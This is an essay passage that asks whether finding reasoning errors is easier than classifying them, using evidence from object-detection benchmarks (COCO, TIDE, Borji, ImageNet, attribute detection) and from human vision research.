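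The comparison between COCO and LVIS fits the earlier point that a longer list of options makes a task harder, but the effect varies. In 2023, Zong, Song and Liu reported that their detector Co-DETR scored 66.0 on COCO and 67.9 on LVIS. The similar scores don't prove that LVIS's extra classes had become easy, because LVIS ignores many false detections.

Improving localisation can also make classification worse. Bolya and colleagues examined a version of Mask R-CNN that ranks its object outlines partly by how well they seem to fit. The loss from poor localisation fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, but the loss from misclassification rose from 3.1 to 3.6, and the overall score hardly changed. When the detector gave more weight to fit, its confidence became a worse guide to whether the class was right.

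Some apparent model errors are due to faulty annotations. Bolya and colleagues checked Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident errors of each type on COCO and found wrong or doubtful annotations behind 32 of the localisation errors and seven of the classification errors. Most of the 32 involved groups of objects that the annotators should have marked as a crowd. In ErrorRadar, by contrast, human experts matched the annotators more often on the step than on the category. Poor labels may therefore lower the location score more than the category score in COCO, and the category score more than the location score in ErrorRadar.

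A localisation error can also come from the classifier rather than from the part of the detector that places boxes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, attributes most of TIDE's localisation errors to failures in the classification component. This can happen because a detector usually produces many overlapping boxes, keeps the one with the highest score and discards its neighbours. As Zou and colleagues point out, the highest-scoring box may not fit best. The detector could have drawn a good box and discarded it because the classifier gave a worse one a higher score. TIDE's figures are therefore better evidence of which output errors reduce performance most than of whether the detector is worse at locating or classifying objects.

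### Classifying objects in perfect boxes

A more direct way to isolate classification is to give the model the true location. Borji (2020) did this in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* by training a standard image classifier on the contents of annotators' boxes, then using it to label the annotated boxes in the test images. A similar experiment for reasoning traces, which seems to be missing, would give a verifier the true step and have it classify the error.

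| Dataset | Classes | Objects classified correctly (%) | Average precision with perfect boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| COCO | 80 | 86.7 | 78.2 |
| OpenImages | 500 | 69.0 | 58.9 |

Even with perfect boxes, the classifier fell well short of a perfect score on the larger datasets. Localisation errors cannot explain this shortfall, so it is the best evidence here for Yan and colleagues' view. The number of classes is probably not the only reason for the decline, because the datasets also differ in their images and annotations.

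The best detector that Borji considered scored 46.9% on COCO. Using this classifier on perfect boxes would raise the score by 31.3 points, leaving it 21.8 points short of 100%. The 31.3-point gain reflects more than localisation, because a detector that finds its own boxes can also miss objects and report some that don't exist.

Borji concludes that classification is the largest source of error in modern detectors, but counts missed objects as classification errors. Bolya and colleagues count most missed objects separately, which may explain why TIDE's results for COCO seem to conflict with Borji's. If a detector never reports a small bird in a tree, it is hard to say whether it failed to find the bird or failed to recognise it. Bolya and colleagues also criticise an earlier version of the analysis for correcting one type of error after another, which makes the result depend on the order.

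Borji's experiments also show that a model can often name an object without seeing it. When the classifier was trained and tested only on the area around each object in PASCAL VOC, it named 79.6% of the objects correctly, compared with 94.8% from the objects themselves. Always answering "person" would be correct for over a third of the objects, but for far fewer than 79.6%. The surroundings help because, for example, a boat is usually on water. The steps around an error may also help a verifier classify it, since an error in a solution full of careful algebra is more likely to be a slip in arithmetic than a gap in knowledge.

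ImageNet's localisation task seems at first to show that finding an object is much harder than naming it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes the task, which uses images from 1,000 classes. A system makes five guesses per image, each with a class and a box, and succeeds if at least one guess has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. The 2012 winner failed on 15.3% of the images when only the class counted and on 33.5% when the box counted too. For the 2015 winner, these error rates were 3.6% and 9.0%.

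The second error rate is higher by construction, because a system that gets the class wrong fails both tests. As with MR-GSM8K's scores for explanations, the useful figure is the success rate on the second task among cases that passed the first. This was about 79% for the 2012 winner and 94% for the 2015 winner. By 2015, a system that could name the main object in an image could nearly always locate it roughly. This does not show whether naming or locating is easier, because the benchmark gives no credit for a good box with the wrong label.

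### Finding objects without naming them

The idea that localisation comes first may come partly from how many detectors work. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind, then classifies them. One early system, R-CNN, started from about 2,000 overlapping regions per image. Including the right place among 2,000 candidates is much easier than choosing it, so good proposals do not mean that localisation is solved.

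Kim, Lin and colleagues provide better evidence in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify* (2021). An ordinary detector learns to treat everything without a label as background, and so to ignore unfamiliar objects. Their Object Localization Network has no classifier and scores each box only by its predicted fit to some object. They trained it on 20 of COCO's classes and tested it on the other 60, where it found more objects than comparable methods that used a classifier.

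The network could therefore find kinds of objects that were not labelled in its training data, and learning to classify seems to have made this harder for the other methods. A verifier might similarly detect that a step is wrong without being able to classify the error. But the object detection test measures how many objects the proposed boxes cover and does not penalise boxes around nothing, whereas a verifier that has to pick one step is marked wrong if it picks a different one.

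According to Zou and colleagues, who cover the field up to 2022, detectors still struggled to find objects from unknown classes, although people discover unfamiliar objects instinctively.

A model can also learn in the other direction, from classes to locations. Zou and colleagues describe detectors that learn something about where objects are from training images with labels such as "dog" but no boxes. One method covers different parts of an image and checks when the model's confidence in "dog" drops sharply, which suggests that the covered part contained the dog. This resembles the separate-evidence explanation for reasoning errors, in which a verifier can use the type of an error to find the step.

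### Attributes may be a closer match

An error category is more like an attribute of an object, such as its colour, material or condition, than like the object's class. A chair occupies the same box whether it is wooden or plastic, and the step 60 + 18 = 78 in the notebook problem is wrong whether we call it a reasoning error or a misinterpretation. Someone can therefore find the chair or the faulty step and still misidentify its material or category.

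An object can also have several attributes at once, though it usually belongs to only one object class. A chair can be wooden, brown and broken. If ErrorRadar treated its categories as attributes, annotators could label the student who calculated an area instead of a perimeter with both a knowledge error and a misinterpretation, rather than having to choose between them.

Researchers have tested how well open-vocabulary detectors, which compare regions of an image with written descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list, recognise attributes. *Open-Vocabulary Attribute Detection* (Bravo, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) labelled objects from COCO's 80 classes using a set of 117 attributes. In one version of its test, OVAD, the model receives the true boxes, so location errors can't lower its score. Models that recognise common objects well still made many mistakes about their attributes.

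Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues made the choice deliberately difficult in *The Devil Is in the Fine-Grained Details* (2024). In their benchmark, FG-OVD, a detector must match each object with its correct description and reject others that differ in a property such as colour, pattern or material. It might have to choose between "a brown wooden chair" and "a brown metal chair". Detectors that had done well on standard tests struggled to make these distinctions.

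These results support a narrower version of Yan and colleagues' comparison. Detectors can be good at finding objects but poor at telling apart descriptions that fit the same kind of object. However, Bianchi and colleagues made their tests harder by choosing wrong descriptions that were close to the right one. In a comparable localisation test, detectors would have to choose between boxes that differed by a few pixels, and TIDE's results at high thresholds suggest that they would do badly on that too.

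### Do people know that something is there before they know what it is?

Psychologists have disagreed about a similar question in human vision. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher, in *Visual Recognition* (2005), showed people photographs for a fraction of a second. In one task, viewers said whether the picture contained an object. In another, they named the object's general category, such as bird or car. In the third, they made a finer distinction, such as telling a pigeon from other birds.

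At each exposure time, people named an object's general category as quickly and accurately as they detected the object. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher concluded that by the time people know something is there, they already know what it is. Identifying the object more specifically took longer and produced more mistakes.

In *Object Detection and Basic-Level Categorization* (2008), Mack, Gauthier and colleagues challenged the idea that detecting and categorising an object are the same process. If they were, anything that made the picture harder to see should affect both equally. But turning the objects upside down or degrading the images hurt categorisation more than detection. Bowers and Jones also found an advantage for detection in *Detecting Objects Is Easier than Categorizing Them* (2008).

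The later experiments make it hard to argue that people always detect and categorise objects together. But the original result still shows that detection may have no measurable advantage over categorisation when the pictures are clear and the categories are very different. All three studies are compatible with the idea that how hard it is to categorise an object depends on the categories and the quality of the evidence.

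If telling error categories apart is like telling birds from cars, the results of Grill-Spector and Kanwisher count against the idea that errors are inherently easier to locate than to classify. If it is more like telling pigeons from other birds, even those results favour Yan and colleagues. Calculation and reasoning errors are often confused, which suggests that at least some error categories require the finer kind of distinction.

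However, neither side tested localisation. Viewers reported whether an object was present, not where it was. The equivalent for a verifier is deciding whether a solution contains any error, which differs from finding the first wrong step.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A detector can be slightly wrong about a location and still get full credit, while a verifier that chooses step 4 instead of step 3 gets none. The closest equivalent to an IoU threshold is a score that accepts nearby steps, which some agent benchmarks use. The points Mask R-CNN lost to poor localisation rose from 6.2 to 55.1 when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9, so this difference in scoring could easily determine which task looks harder.

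On the other hand, a verifier receives a solution already divided into steps and only has to choose a step number, whereas a detector has to predict all four edges of a box. The number of objects in an image is also unknown to the detector, while every solution in ErrorRadar contains an error. Detection is therefore more forgiving than step accuracy in one respect and more demanding in others, and there is no obvious way to convert a gap on COCO into an expected gap on ErrorRadar.

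Annotators can also usually tell what an object is by looking at it, apart from occasional borderline cases such as mannequins, whereas a solution may not show what caused an error. A photograph of a broken window is a closer comparison. Anyone can point to the window, but it may be impossible to tell from the picture whether a ball or a storm broke it. This comparison gives Yan and colleagues a better argument than object detection does, at least for categories that describe what a student was thinking. It applies less to categories that annotators can check against the text, such as an invalid tool call.

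An error in one step can also cause errors in later steps, whereas one dog in a photograph does not cause another to appear. A detector gets credit for each dog it finds, but a verifier that picks step 5 of the notebook solution gets no credit, because the error there is only a consequence of the mistake in step 3. Object detection doesn't require finding an original mistake, so even if objects were always easier to find than to name, errors might not be easier to locate than to classify.
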